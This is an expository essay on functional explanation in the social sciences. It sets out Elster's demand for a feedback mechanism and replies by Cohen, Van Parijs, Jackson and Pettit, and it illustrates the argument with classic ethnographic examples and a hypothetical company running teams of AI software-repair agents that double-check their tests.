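# Functional explanation of collective behavior and the demand for a feedback mechanism

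## What it means to explain a group's behavior by its benefits

A functional explanation accounts for a pattern of behavior by pointing to something the pattern brings about, usually a benefit to someone. Biologists explain this way when they say that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Social scientists have explained groups this way since their field began. Émile Durkheim, a founder of French sociology, held that societies divide labor because the division binds their members together, and Karl Marx that the state exists to serve the ruling class. The philosopher Harold Kincaid uses both examples in *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science*. He observes that the purposes in such explanations generally belong to a society or group rather than to any individual, which is why critics have found the explanations mysterious. Kincaid still finds some of them compelling,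 and thinks such explanations are common in some of the best current social science.

Plenty of effects have no explanatory role at all. The heart makes a noise as well as pumping blood, and Manning's entry *Functional explanation* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the noise to mark off a function from a mere effect. Doctors find the noise useful, but nobody supposes that animals have hearts for the sake of it. A function, in the sense that counts for explanation, is an effect that explains why a pattern is there or why it lasts. (A goal is something else: an outcome that a system would change its behavior to reach if circumstances changed.)

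### Causes, intentions and consequences

The political theorist Jon Elster, in an essay for Roemer's collection *Analytical Marxism* (1986), distinguishes explanation by causes, by intended consequences and by actual consequences. An example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose essay follows Elster's, shows how they differ. Over some decades, large factories replace an industry's small workshops and produce each unit more cheaply. An explanation by causes might be that a new engine was too big for a workshop. An explanation by intended consequences would be that the owners expected the savings and built accordingly. An explanation by actual consequences is that factories grew because growth does bring savings, whether or not any owner had savings in mind.

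Functional explanation is one way of explaining a pattern of behavior by its actual consequences. Elster uses the term only when those consequences benefit someone or something. He adds that people who give functional explanations usually make the stronger claim that the pattern is the best possible in some respect, which at least makes the theory easier to test.

Intended consequences are easy to confuse with actual ones, but the difference is clear when the owners are mistaken. Suppose they acted because they expected savings, and there were none. Their expectation still explains what they did, but the functional explanation fails because it depends on actual savings.

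All three kinds of explanation are causal in a broad sense. The owners' expectation is a cause of what they do, and if the savings explain anything, they must do so through some chain of events. In his course notes *Interrogations #9. Functional Explanation*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright suggests that Elster should strictly have called them simple causal, causal-intentional and causal-functional explanations.

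### An effect that comes too late

The savings from larger factories come after the factories have grown. If a festival brings a village closer together, the closeness comes after the festival. But causes come before their effects, so a functional explanation seems to run backwards in time, and critics have rejected the whole method for that reason.

Elster replies that a functional explanation applies to a repeated pattern, never to a single event. Suppose a village holds a festival every summer. This year's festival leaves the neighbors on better terms, so more of them help organize the next one, which has the same effect. Every cause precedes its effect, because the good feeling left by one festival helps to explain the next festival, not the one that produced it. Elster assumes that some feedback of this sort underlies every functional explanation.

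A festival's benefits can therefore explain why the villagers kept holding it, but not why they held the first one. Perhaps they were celebrating a harvest, or a landlord was paying for the beer.

In *Rules of the Sociological Method* (1895), Durkheim argued that showing a social fact is useful does not explain how it originated, because needing a thing cannot bring it into existence. One of his examples is the legal rule that a married woman's husband is the father of her children, which French law had kept almost unchanged from Roman law. In Rome the rule protected the father's property rights over the children, but by Durkheim's day it protected the children's rights. Because the rule stayed nearly the same while its use changed, something other than its present use must explain why it exists.

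Yet Durkheim also thought that an effect can sustain its own cause. People punish crimes because a crime offends feelings that the whole community holds strongly. Punishment keeps those feelings strong, and Durkheim thought they would soon weaken if offenses went unpunished. The preserved feelings then lead people to punish the next crime, which is the repeated pattern that Elster described ninety years later.

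Cohen instead explains the growth of the factories by a fact that was true of the industry beforehand, that larger factories *would* bring savings, rather than by the later savings themselves. A society might likewise take up a religion because it already needs one to hold together. Since the fact comes before the change it explains, this version has no problem with time, and unlike Elster's it could in principle cover the first instance as well as the later ones. But it requires a fact about what would happen to make something happen, which raises the question of how it could do so.

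Both men agree that a benefit is not enough. Cohen imagines ten communities without a religion, each close to falling apart for want of one. A prophet visits them all. One community accepts the prophet's teaching, and it does so because its members like the prophet's looks. The other nine perish. The survivor needed a religion and has a religion, but it does not have a religion *because* it needed one. (The benefit does explain something in this story: why the only community still standing is a religious one. That is a fact about which communities are left, and it tells us nothing about why this one converted.)

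### Rituals, peacemaking and unequal rewards

The best-known functional explanations in social science vary a good deal in how much they offer beyond the benefit itself.

In *The Elementary Forms of the Religious Life* (1912), Durkheim drew on reports that the Arunta of central Australia used basically one kind of ceremony to make their totem animal multiply, to initiate young men, and to atone for shedding blood in front of women. Quite different rites could also serve a single end. People who wanted the totem species to flourish might make offerings, imitate the animal, or act out the deeds of their ancestors. Since the official aims vary while the ceremony stays much the same, Durkheim concluded that the real function lies in what all the rites have in common. People assemble, feel the same things and act together, and in doing so the group reaffirms itself.

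This is a good reason to look past the rites' official aims. It is a weaker reason to think that people keep up the rites because of their effect on the group, since an effect common to every ritual could still be a by-product. Durkheim does say that worshippers return to ordinary life with more courage and energy. If that feeling helps bring them to the next ceremony, his account has the beginnings of a feedback loop.

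A. R. Radcliffe-Brown, a British anthropologist, gave a more detailed case in *The Interpretation of Andamanese Customs and Beliefs*, a chapter of his 1922 book on the Andaman Islanders of the Bay of Bengal. When two local groups in the north of the islands wanted to end a quarrel, they held a dance. One side shouted, made threatening gestures and shook each member of the other side hard, while the other side stood still and tried to show neither fear nor resentment. Then the former enemies embraced, wept together and exchanged weapons. Radcliffe-Brown remarks that the exchange should secure at least a few months of peace, since a man can hardly attack someone whose bow he is carrying. He describes the dance's purpose as replacing enmity with friendship, and its "social function" as restoring solidarity between the two groups.

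Radcliffe-Brown used "social function" to mean the effects of a custom on a society's cohesion, so saying that the dance has a social function only describes what it does. He also set aside the question of how the dance began, because the islands had no historical records. A further hypothesis turns the description into an explanation. He proposed that a society depends on certain shared sentiments that its members are not born with, and that ceremonies keep these sentiments strong enough in adults and pass them on to the next generation. Children who grow up with the ceremonies therefore come to have the feelings the ceremonies express, and presumably go on to perform the ceremonies themselves.

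The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Radcliffe-Brown avoided comparison with other peoples as a matter of method, so his chapter doesn't show how quarrels ended where nobody danced. He also admits that he had not looked for counterexamples to a related claim, about the protective power that the islanders saw in useful materials, because he only thought of the explanation after leaving the islands.

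The American sociologists Kingsley Davis and Wilbert Moore applied the method in 1945 to social stratification, the ranking of people into layers with unequal income and standing. According to the encyclopedia entry *functional theory of stratification*, they argued that unequal rewards give talented people a reason to undertake long training, so that the most talented end up in the positions that matter most to society. They called inequality an "unconsciously evolved device" for this. The theory was influential and fiercely criticized. One objection is that family wealth often decides who gets the training, in which case the high rewards don't determine who fills the positions. Another is that "evolved" suggests that societies with flatter rewards did worse and either disappeared or changed their ways, which the phrase alone does not establish.

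The vocabulary for effects that nobody intended comes from *Manifest and Latent Functions* (Merton, 1957). Robert Merton, an American sociologist, wanted to stop colleagues from confusing people's motives with the results of what they do. He defined functions as consequences that help a person, group or society to adapt. They are manifest if people intend them and latent if people neither intend nor recognize them. His main example is the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremony does not produce rain, but it brings the group's scattered members together for a common activity, which may strengthen their sense of belonging to one another. An observer who considered only the rain would have to put the ceremony's survival down to superstition or inertia.

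Cohen complains that Merton never properly separates finding a function from explaining something by it, which leaves it unclear whether Merton thought the latent function explains why the Hopi hold the ceremony. Cohen illustrates the problem with another of Merton's examples. In the 1920s, researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant varied the lighting to see how it affected output. Output rose both in the groups whose lighting changed and in the group whose lighting stayed the same. The researchers eventually turned to how the experiment affected the workers' view of themselves and relations among them. Those effects may well be latent functions of the experiment in Merton's sense, but they cannot explain why it took place, because it was done to learn about lighting.

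### Functionalism is a separate doctrine

Anthropologists such as Radcliffe-Brown and Bronisław Malinowski held a general view of society, known as functionalism, that goes far beyond any single functional explanation. Cohen finds three theses in it, each stronger than the one before:

1. All the elements of social life are connected and strongly influence one another.
2. All of them support one another, and so support the whole society that they make up.
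3. Each element is as it is *because* of its contribution to the whole.

Malinowski even wrote that "every custom, material object, idea and belief fulfils some vital function". An obvious objection is that societies are full of conflict, strain and crisis. Critics, notably Marxists, have also considered the doctrine conservative, because if every custom is useful, there seems to be little room for desirable change.

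None of this counts against functional explanation itself. Someone can believe that a peacemaking dance persists because it ends feuds and also that the same people's marriage rules do only harm. The benefit also doesn't have to go to society as a whole. A code of silence may last because it protects a criminal gang, even though it harms everyone else. Marxists gave this kind of explanation when they said that a law or an ideology exists because it serves the ruling class, and Cohen suspects that their dislike of functionalism kept them from admitting it.

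The freedom to choose a beneficiary makes the method easy to abuse. Elster complains that Marxist writers attribute the benefit sometimes to the ruling class and sometimes to society in general. They can also follow the consequences for as long or as short a time as suits them. A custom that badly harms its followers this year may benefit them in twenty years, so a writer determined to find a benefit can usually choose a period that shows one. A functional explanation therefore has to name the pattern, the effect, the beneficiary and the period before anyone can test it.

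### Ten teams of software agents

The same questions arise for groups whose members are not people, such as groups of AI agents. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files and running other programs. An agent collective is several agents whose actions depend on one another, considered as one system. Its operator is the person or firm that sets it up, runs it, changes it or shuts it down.

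Suppose a company operates ten such teams to repair software. In each team, one agent receives a fault report, writes a repair and runs a set of tests on it, and the team then releases the repair to customers. In some teams, a second agent reruns every test before release, although nobody assigned it this job, the instructions don't mention it, and no engineer planned it. The teams that double-check release fewer faults than the teams that don't.

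A team's habit of having a second agent rerun the tests might be explained in three ways. A causal explanation is easy to find. Perhaps the teams that do this happened to work on software whose tests sometimes fail at random, and agents tend to rerun such tests. There may also be an intentional explanation, if the second agent's working notes record that it is rerunning the tests to catch faults. The functional explanation is that the double-check persists in these teams because it lowers the number of faults they release.

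Elster's warning about convenient choices applies here. Customers gain from the double-check, and so does the company, which pays for the extra computing but gets fewer complaints. It is less clear that the agents gain anything. The habit may be a net loss over a single afternoon but a net gain over three months. So we will take the effect to be fewer released faults, the beneficiary to be the company, and the period to be three months.

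Even then, the lower fault count might have nothing to do with why the agents double-check. Teams with a light workload might have time to rerun tests and also make fewer mistakes in the first place, so the workload would explain both the habit and most of the good record. If double-checking does catch the faults, its success on one release may still not affect whether the agents do it for the next. A fault caught on Monday never reaches a customer, so it generates no complaint, and on Tuesday the second agent may not know what Monday's rerun achieved. If Monday's result has no influence on Tuesday, the agent would rerun the tests even in a team where double-checking had never caught a fault.

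## Elster's demand for a feedback loop

If the double-check persists because it catches faults, then catching one on Monday must somehow make double-checking more likely on Tuesday. Elster wrote a link of this kind into his definition of functional explanation. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), he held that a function explains an institution or a pattern of behavior if and only if:

1. the pattern has a certain effect;
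2. the effect benefits a particular group;
3. the people who produce the pattern don't intend the effect;
4. the people who benefit don't recognize the effect, or at least don't recognize that the pattern causes it; and
5. the effect maintains the pattern through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group that benefits.

The village festival can satisfy all of these conditions, so long as the neighbors don't notice that it puts them on better terms. If they do notice and hold the festival to keep the peace, Elster would explain it by their intentions instead.

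The last two conditions can both hold, although it may seem odd for a benefit to work through people who don't know where it comes from. Suppose the company with the ten software teams regularly shuts down the team that draws the most complaints and replaces it with a copy of one of the others. The managers look only at the complaint figures. Double-checking then survives because it benefits the company, even though nobody there knows that the agents do it.

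The economist William Jackson, in *Functional explanation in economics* (2002), objects to Elster's requirement that the benefit go unrecognized. People often notice a benefit they did not foresee and keep the practice going for that reason. Elster's definition excludes such cases, and Jackson complains that this leaves natural selection as the only feedback loop that could count. These cases don't fit neatly under intentional explanation either, because people can only notice a benefit that has already occurred.

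The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, in *El marxismo funcionalista rehabilitado* (1986), gives another reason to relax the fourth condition. He thinks the most important feedback loop in social life is reinforcement, in which an individual becomes more likely to repeat a behavior because of its results. Reinforcement requires someone to notice, if only vaguely and occasionally, that the habit causes the benefit, although most people may be unaware of it most of the time. If the fourth condition rules out even that much awareness, it rules out many cases in which a benefit does keep a practice going.

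### Benefits that explain nothing

Van Parijs finds two premises in Elster's case against functional explanation. The first is that no one need take an explanation in social science seriously until its proponent supplies a mechanism. The second is that functional explanations in social science, unlike those in biology, have no suitable mechanism. Van Parijs accepts the first premise but rejects the second.

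Elster argues that a functional explanation needs a feedback loop because a pattern can reliably have a real benefit for reasons unrelated to why the pattern exists. The benefit alone therefore does not explain the pattern, even if it looks like a good explanation.

Sometimes behavior benefits someone only by accident. The German sociologist Georg Simmel distinguished a ruler who sets two parties against each other to control them from a bystander who merely profits from their quarrel. Elster takes up the distinction in his 1986 essay, *Further thoughts on Marxism, functionalism and game theory*. Marx quotes an English proverb, "when thieves fall out, honest men come by their own", and the honest men in it are bystanders who did nothing to start the quarrel. A police force that deliberately started a gang war would be in the ruler's position. The software teams also have a bystander, a firm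 that rents computing time to the company. It earns a little more whenever an agent reruns a test, but nobody would say the agents rerun tests for that firm's sake.

Elster accuses Marx of confusing the two positions in an 1870 letter about English and Irish workers. According to Marx, the English worker hated the Irish worker as a competitor who lowered wages, and felt like a member of a ruling nation beside him. Marx said that this hostility weakened the English working class, which suited its employers, and that the press, the pulpit and the comic papers kept it alive artificially. Elster finds the first half of this account more plausible than the second. People who are dominated can ease their frustration by looking down on someone else, so the prejudice could have arisen without the employers' help, even though they gained from it. He allows that the ruling classes could have intensified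 the hostility, but doubts that they could have created it. His argument is psychological, and he offers no evidence about the effect of English newspapers.

If employers did plan the division, the explanation is intentional and raises no special problem of method. Van Parijs remarks that academic Marxists have tended to avoid such conspiracy stories while still wanting to explain institutions by how they serve the ruling class. They then have to explain how a benefit that nobody planned keeps the institution going.

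In other cases the pattern and the benefit have a common cause. Elster takes his example from the French historian Paul Veyne, who asked why the subjects of ancient rulers accepted their position. Veyne answered that people tend to adjust their beliefs to a situation they can't change. Their resignation was useful to the rulers, though the rulers could have kept power by force if necessary. Severe inequality both led people to resign themselves and made their resignation useful. Under moderate inequality they would not have resigned themselves, but they would not have revolted either. So resignation occurs whenever it would help the rulers, but that help doesn't explain it. This is a stronger example than the light workload that might give a software team both time to rerun tests and a good record, because here the match between pattern and benefit has no exceptions.

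Elster then changes the story to show how one cause can preempt another. He supposes that ancient rulers could persuade their subjects that their rule was just, and did so whenever the subjects thought otherwise. (Elster doesn't believe they had this power.) The rulers' interest would then guarantee the belief. But where the subjects had already resigned themselves, the rulers wouldn't have needed to act, and the subjects would still have produced the belief themselves. Similarly, the software company might be ready to order a double-check in any team that lacked one. If a team's agents already rerun tests because the tests are unreliable, the company's interest ensures that there will be a double-check but doesn't explain the one that exists.

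### Benefits that arrive late

*Marx's Politics*, an essay in the London Review of Books, notes that Marxists have explained some social phenomena by their short-term role in maintaining capitalism and others by their long-term role in ending it. With both kinds of explanation available, very little could count as evidence against the method.

Elster pointed out in 1979 that long-term benefits also conflict with a feedback loop. When a government acts against the immediate interests of capitalists, Marxists sometimes say that it is protecting capitalists' long-term interests. But if the policy lasts because of its effects on capitalists, the early harm should end it before the later benefit arrives. Only someone who can plan will accept a loss now for a gain later, so this kind of explanation becomes a conspiracy theory without evidence of a conspiracy.

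That is right for a loop that responds quickly, but a slow one may not respond to the early loss at all. Double-checking uses extra computing every afternoon and reduces the software company's complaints over three months. A manager who cut the most expensive team each week would remove the habit before its benefits appeared, while a manager who compared costs and complaints once a quarter would keep it. So the person proposing the explanation isn't free to choose the period, because it depends on how often the feedback operates.

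Marx's account of trade unions has the same difficulty with time. He wrote that unions began as a way to fight over wages and hours, and that without knowing it they were also becoming centers for organizing the working class, which would one day abolish wage labor. Elster concedes that Marx may have meant only that unions were necessary for the revolution, but he suspects Marx was so sure of the revolution that he thought this necessity explained the unions. The distant revolution can't explain why a worker goes on strike this week. Strikers lose wages, and workers who stay on the job also get any raise the strike wins.

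Elster looks for the explanation in the workers' own motives and reasoning. They might cooperate out of long-term self-interest, because they will have to deal with one another again, or because they have come to care about one another. They might also reason badly, each feeling that joining in somehow makes others more likely to join. For the early labor movement, he finds real solidarity a more realistic explanation than calculation. He suggests checking whether workers stood by one another even when they knew exactly when their dealings would end. If they did, long-term self-interest could not be the reason.

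### Inventions that save labor

Elster's criticisms all apply to a case from economics. When wages rise relative to the cost of machinery, new inventions tend to save labor more than capital. The Marxist explanation is that such inventions benefit capitalists by reducing the demand for workers, which holds wages down.

The benefit is not in doubt, but it is hard to see how it could lead to the inventions. Elster says that capital has no eyes to see with and no hands to move. There are only individual capitalists. They do form cartels and employers' associations, but nobody has suggested that these decide which kinds of inventions their members should look for. Elster thinks the underlying idea is that capital's needs are somehow met so reliably that there is no need to ask how. He replies that many of its needs are never met. Even when one is met, the explanation gives no way to tell whether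 it was met by accident.

The feedback loop in Elster's fifth condition would have to pass through the capitalists. But lower wages help every employer, including those who did nothing to save labor, so no single firm has a reason to contribute to lowering them. Lower wages also give firms less reason to economize on labor. If the benefit influences the next round of inventions at all, it probably works against the pattern it was supposed to explain.

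In 1960 the economist W. E. G. Salter showed that higher wages don't explain why inventions tend to save labor. Economists outside the Marxist tradition had argued that they do, because a firm facing higher wages has an incentive to save labor. That explanation seems to need no feedback loop. But when wages rise, the firm first replaces some workers with more machines of the kinds that already exist, until spending another dollar on machines would save no more than a dollar in wages. After that it may want to find cheaper methods, but it has no particular reason to want methods that save labor. An invention that cuts five dollars from the wage bill is worth exactly as much to the firm as one that cuts five dollars from the cost of machinery.

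William Fellner proposed a rescue in 1961. If firms expect wages to *keep* rising, they have a reason to direct their research toward saving labor now. Elster asks why they would expect this. Perhaps each firm thinks that the others will not mechanize, so that the demand for workers will stay high. But the others know what it knows, and it has no reason to think them less rational than itself. If they all mechanize, wages will not keep rising, and a firm that steered its research toward saving labor will have paid for nothing. If none of them does, each would have done better to mechanize. Whatever a firm expects the others to do, it should do the opposite, and the others are reasoning in the same way. Elster concludes that the assumption of rational firms cannot by itself predict what they will do. (Firms might have other reasons to expect dearer labor, such as a shrinking workforce, which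 he doesn't discuss.)

He then offers some explanations by ordinary causes. One, from the economic historian Paul David, is that high wages lead firms to adopt methods that use a lot of machinery. Inventors improve whatever methods are in use, and their improvements favor neither labor nor capital. But improvement happens to be faster among the methods that use more machinery, so industry as a whole moves toward using less labor. Another possibility is that managers pay more attention to labor because it has just become more expensive.

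Elster presents these as candidates and doesn't try to choose between them. In either case, capitalists as a class gain from labor-saving inventions, but this gain doesn't help cause the inventions.

### How much of the loop must one know?

In his 1986 essay, Elster also asks whether a person has to know the feedback loop to give a functional explanation. He distinguishes four kinds of functionalism by their answers.

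Naive functionalists tacitly assume that pointing to a benefit is enough. Elster finds this kind of functionalism in Marx and most later Marxists, and the examples above are aimed at it. More careful functionalists say that it is enough to know roughly what sort of process is involved, as biologists can rely on natural selection without tracing the history of every trait. Elster rejects the comparison with biology because he thinks societies change too quickly to adapt as species do. Cohen holds that it is enough to have a well-supported generalization that whenever a pattern would have a certain benefit, the pattern occurs. The most demanding view is that an explanation is valid only if it supplies the entire feedback loop.

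Elster had once been close to the most demanding view, believing that the only way to improve a functional explanation was to produce the actual mechanism. He now called this "excessively purist", at least in principle, and used an example about social mobility to show what was wrong with it.

Suppose the most able members of the lower class can rise into the ruling class, and the regime prospers as a result. Prosperity makes the regime seem legitimate, so people try to improve their own position rather than start a revolution. Prosperity also creates more openings at the top. Together, these effects increase social mobility, which completes the feedback loop.

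A historian might know only that mobility occurs whenever it would make a regime prosper. This correlation could be misleading, like the one between resignation and inequality. The historian can strengthen the explanation by showing that prosperity leads to legitimacy and new openings, and that mobility occurs whenever it would lead to those. Some other cause is then less likely to be responsible. The explanation still accounts for mobility by its consequences, because the historian hasn't shown how legitimacy and openings get people to move up. If the historian shows that too, it becomes an ordinary causal explanation, which is why Elster still regards functional explanation as second best.

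The concession was narrow, as Elster still thought that looking for the full loop was the only workable strategy in practice. Veyne's example of resigned subjects shows why. A historian who studied more ancient societies would find resignation wherever it was useful to rulers, and each case would seem to support the functional explanation. The historian would discover the mistake only by asking how the rulers' advantage could have affected what their subjects believed.

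Jackson agrees that explanations should eventually reveal causes, but he calls it purist to reject functional explanations for not doing so, since hardly any theory in social science gives the full causes of what it describes. He also worries that a theorist pressed to name a mechanism will settle on one too early and neglect others that matter just as much. His warning about bad mechanisms is fair, but it doesn't help the naive functionalist, who hasn't ruled out that the benefit is an accident.

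### Did Elster attack a caricature?

In a 1986 symposium on Elster's book *Making Sense of Marx*, the philosopher Allen Wood accepted that Marx's own functional explanations were defective. But he disputed Elster's attempt to turn their defects into an objection of principle, which he thought depended on a caricature of how such explanations work. Elster rejected this argument in his reply, though he conceded a separate point. He also said that Wood had tied the criticism of functional explanation too closely to Elster's methodological individualism, the doctrine that explanations in social science must ultimately refer to individual people. If Elster is right, someone who rejects the doctrine could still accept the criticism.

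In his essay in *Analytical Marxism*, Elster says he is concerned with the form of functionalism that had mattered historically and was still central in many quarters, and not really with the sophisticated defenses of recent years. Van Parijs disagrees with Elster's conclusion but agrees that this target was no straw man. He thought functionalist Marxism was still present in a good deal of research and teaching. He also counted two of the most exciting recent developments in Marxist theory as versions of it: Cohen's reconstruction of Marx's theory of history, and the work of the French "regulation" economists on how capitalism stabilizes itself.

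Van Parijs thinks Elster sets the standard too high. Elster attacks, among other positions, the claim that *every* institution and pattern of behavior has hidden benefits that explain it. Van Parijs agrees that nobody can seriously defend this claim, but points out that nobody can defend its equivalent in biology either. Biologists accept that natural selection may not yet have acted on a trait, and that some of a trait's useful effects do not explain why it exists. Functional explanation is still respectable in biology. For social science, Van Parijs asks only for a mechanism that makes it sensible to explain many institutions by some of their consequences.

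Elster's later work allows for this. His chapter *Explanation by Consequences and Natural Selection* names reinforcement and selection as the two main ways in which the consequences of a recurrent behavior can make it more likely to recur. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Explaining Social Behavior*, the book that contains the chapter, objects to his continuing doubts and calls explanations by feedback loop common and powerful in social science. By this stage the two sides disagree less about what a functional explanation needs than about how often social scientists can supply it.

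In *Reply to comments* (1983), Elster ranked his critics by how far they disagreed with him. Van Parijs was quite close, differing from him only over the nature and importance of the unplanned mechanisms that can support a functional explanation. Cohen was further away because he held that such an explanation required no knowledge of the mechanism.

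## Whether the loop must be known, or must have operated

Elster required that the feedback loop has run and that the person giving the explanation knows what it is. Cohen accepts that something must connect a benefit with the pattern it explains, but thinks we can be justified in giving the explanation before we find the connection. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2000) relaxes the requirement that the loop has run. He argues that the benefit still explains something if the loop would run when something disturbed the pattern, even if it never has.

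The software company could be in either position. Its engineers might find that agents double-check wherever double-checking would reduce faults, without knowing why. Or they might know that a manager would order the agents to resume double-checking if they ever stopped, although they never have.

### Explaining without the mechanism

In his essay for Roemer's collection, Cohen gives the example of an industry in which large factories replace small workshops. Suppose an economist studies many industries and finds that plants grow where growth would bring savings and not otherwise. Cohen thinks it is then plausible that they grow *because* growth brings savings. The economist can conclude this without knowing whether managers planned the growth or competition ruined the firms that stayed small.

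The conclusion rests on a consequence law, a generalization that a pattern occurs whenever it would have a certain effect. Elster's version is "If (if A, then B), then A", where A is the pattern and B is the benefit. For the factories, if growth would bring savings, then growth occurs.

The inner "if" has to be read as a claim about what would happen. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Every industry that had *not* grown would then meet the law's condition, so by the law it must have grown. The law would reduce to the claim that all industries grow, regardless of savings. Reading the "if" as "would" avoids this but makes the law harder to check. Nobody can observe what a factory would save in an industry that has only workshops, so the economist has to estimate it from similar industries or from engineers' figures.

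Cohen's ten communities without a religion show another way to misjudge a consequence law. All ten needed a religion but only one adopted one, so the law that societies adopt a religion whenever they need one fails in nine cases. Because those nine communities perished, a historian arriving a century later would find only the one that adopted a religion and would see no exceptions. Anyone testing a consequence law therefore needs a record of the groups that perished as well as those that survived.

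Cohen points out that people often explain things before they know the mechanism. Someone who has never heard of oxygen can be certain that a match lit because somebody struck it. Someone who knew no genetics, but saw one insect species after another develop resistance to new pesticides, would naturally conclude that they did so because resistance protects them. The repetition across species makes this explanation persuasive. Cohen grants that social scientists may never have had such good evidence for a functional explanation, but adds that their other explanations also rest on weaker evidence than natural scientists can demand.

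### Four ways for a benefit to take effect

Cohen uses the term "elaboration" for an account of how the benefit takes effect. He gives four kinds and does not claim that the list is complete.

In a *purposive* elaboration, managers see that larger factories would cut costs, and they build them to get the savings. They believe that growth would bring savings because it would, and they build because of that belief. This doesn't require competition, since Soviet planners running a whole industry could reason the same way. Elster would call this an explanation by intentions, so here the two men disagree partly about terminology.

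In a *Darwinian* elaboration, no manager knows about the savings. Some firms expand anyway, for prestige, to reduce tension among their managers, or without anyone deciding to. Competition then ruins the firms that stayed small. Cohen says the savings explain why the industry came to consist of large factories, but not why any particular firm grew.

The *Lamarckian* elaboration is named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals develop useful features during their lives and pass them on. Cohen imagines an animal whose teeth become sharper because it keeps chewing food that needs sharp teeth. The animal doesn't intend the change, and the change doesn't require rivals with blunter teeth to die. He thinks ideas can adapt in the same way, since a change of emphasis or a careless inference can fit an old doctrine to a new use.

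Finally, a benefit may influence people who don't fully admit it to themselves. Cohen thinks self-deception would be a fanciful explanation of factory size but a useful one for ideology. In his view, the defenders of an established order usually include cynics, self-deceivers and sincere believers. Having few cynics may benefit the order, since more of them could let the truth leak out to the people below.

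Cohen also thinks Marxists worry too much about sounding like conspiracy theorists. He cites the historian Christopher Hill on the English nobles and gentry who defended the bishops in 1641 because they doubted they could control the state without the church. People with the same interests meet at work and socially, and can arrive at a common policy without holding a meeting about it.

The four elaborations can also combine. Factories might at first grow without a plan, while competition removes the small firms, until managers notice the savings and expand on purpose.

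The consequence law is compatible with all of these stories, but what would end the pattern depends on which is true. If managers build large plants for the savings, persuading them that small plants are cheaper would stop the growth. If competition is responsible, managers' beliefs hardly matter, but a subsidy that kept small firms in business would stop the growth. So even if Cohen is right that the law justifies the explanation, an economist who knows only the law can't say what will happen when circumstances change.

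### Whether statistics can replace the mechanism

Elster eventually found Cohen's position hard to fault in principle but kept some practical objections. Cohen mainly applies consequence laws to Marx's theory of history, in which an economic structure exists because it helps production to develop. The rise of capitalism seems to be the only instance of the law that would explain it. It is also hard to tell when the law's condition holds. Elster finds "beneficial" too vague, and "optimal" may be too demanding, because a historian would then have to work out when capitalism first became the best arrangement for production. Having many instances doesn't always help either. Veyne's resigned subjects fit a consequence law without exception, although severe inequality caused both their resignation and its usefulness. In a 1982 reply to Elster, which a student quotes in Wright's *Interrogations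 #9*, Cohen wrote that we look for "appropriately consonant and discrepant parallel instances". The discrepant instance here would be a society with severe inequality whose rulers gained nothing from resignation, but there is no such society in Elster's version of the story.

The double-check could have the same structure. Suppose some of the company's programs have faults that each show up in only half of test runs. A second run cuts the chance of missing such a fault from a half to a quarter. Where the tests give the same result every time, a second run catches nothing new. Suppose also that agents tend to rerun tests that give inconsistent results. Then they will double-check wherever doing so would reduce faults, and nowhere else. The consequence law holds perfectly, but the inconsistent results explain the habit, and the lower fault count has no influence on it.

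In *Assessing Functional Explanations in the Social Sciences*, Kincaid (1990) is more optimistic about testing. He considers much functionalist work bad science, but he blames how the work was done rather than functional explanation itself, and he discusses ways to confirm functional hypotheses. According to the AcaWiki summary of his article, a functional explanation consists of the claims that a practice has a certain effect and that it exists to promote that effect.

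Evidence that a practice has an effect doesn't show that the effect explains the practice. One of Wright's students compared functional explanations with a cereal commercial that cited a study showing that children who eat breakfast do better in school. The student objected that social class accounted for the difference. Wright replied that the commercial's claim wasn't a functional explanation, because it was only about what breakfast does. A functional explanation would be that children eat breakfast *because* it improves their results. To support that, a researcher would have to show how good results lead to more breakfasts, which even a perfect study of breakfast and grades would not do.

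The philosopher Daniel Steel argues in *Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science* that functional explanations are especially hard to test because they are connected to second-order causal claims. An ordinary causal claim might be that double-checking lowers the fault count. A second-order claim is about the effects of a causal relation, for example that double-checking persists because it lowers the fault count. To test this by statistics alone, the engineers need to do more than compare the teams that double-check with the teams that don't. They need to find out whether double-checking would lower each team's fault count, and then whether that made any difference to the habit, after allowing for everything else about the team, including its erratic tests.

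Steel thinks mechanisms can resolve the difficulty even if we don't describe them in terms of interactions between individuals. For the software company, it might be enough to learn that the team with the fewest complaints regularly replaces the team with the most, without tracing what any one agent does.

Knowing even part of a mechanism is useful. In Elster's example of social mobility, each link the historian adds leaves less for the consequence law to cover. Trying to add another link is also a good check on a correlation. Engineers tracing the effects of the double-check might find that it reduces complaints, but that nobody who reads the complaints has any influence over the agents.

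### Loops that have not run

Pettit agrees with Elster that most functional explanations in social science have no obvious mechanism, a problem he calls the empty black box. Nobody supposes that people designed peacemaking ceremonies or unequal rewards for their social benefits, and in most cases there is no evidence that selection favored them, though he allows that firms in competitive markets may be an exception. Pettit's solution is to ask what would happen if such a pattern came under threat.

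Pettit takes the idea from rational-choice theory, which applies the methods of economics to behavior outside markets and has a similar problem. Its explanations depend on self-interest, but people don't seem to think about their own interests most of the time. They help a friend because that is what friends do, and they return a phone call because it would be rude not to. Pettit supposes that people follow such habits until their interests are seriously threatened, when an "alarm bell" rings and they start to consider their own advantage. An unfamiliar situation, a bad past experience, or the sight of similar people doing better might set off the alarm. On this account, self-interest plays no part in most decisions, but it limits how far a habit can go against a person's interests.

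Pettit compares self-interest to a row of posts on either side of a ball rolling in a straight line. The posts would push the ball back if anything knocked it off course, but nothing ever does. They explain the ball's resilience, the fact that it *would* keep to its course under a range of disturbances, but not why it began to roll straight or why it continues to.

Selection can be on standby in the same way. Pettit calls this virtual selection and illustrates it with golf clubs. Suppose they spread only because people enjoy hitting a small ball with an odd-looking stick. Because the clubs are also expensive and within reach of the city, nearly all members are well-to-do and make useful business contacts there. If fees rose sharply, members would have to reconsider their membership, and doing so would make them notice the contacts. Some might leave anyway and find that they had lost out.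 Pettit expects the clubs would survive, even if their usefulness for business had played no part in their history.

He extends this to some of the classic examples. If a peacemaking ceremony fell out of use, people with a quarrel might miss it and revive it, or powerful people might notice the damage and insist on bringing the ceremony back.

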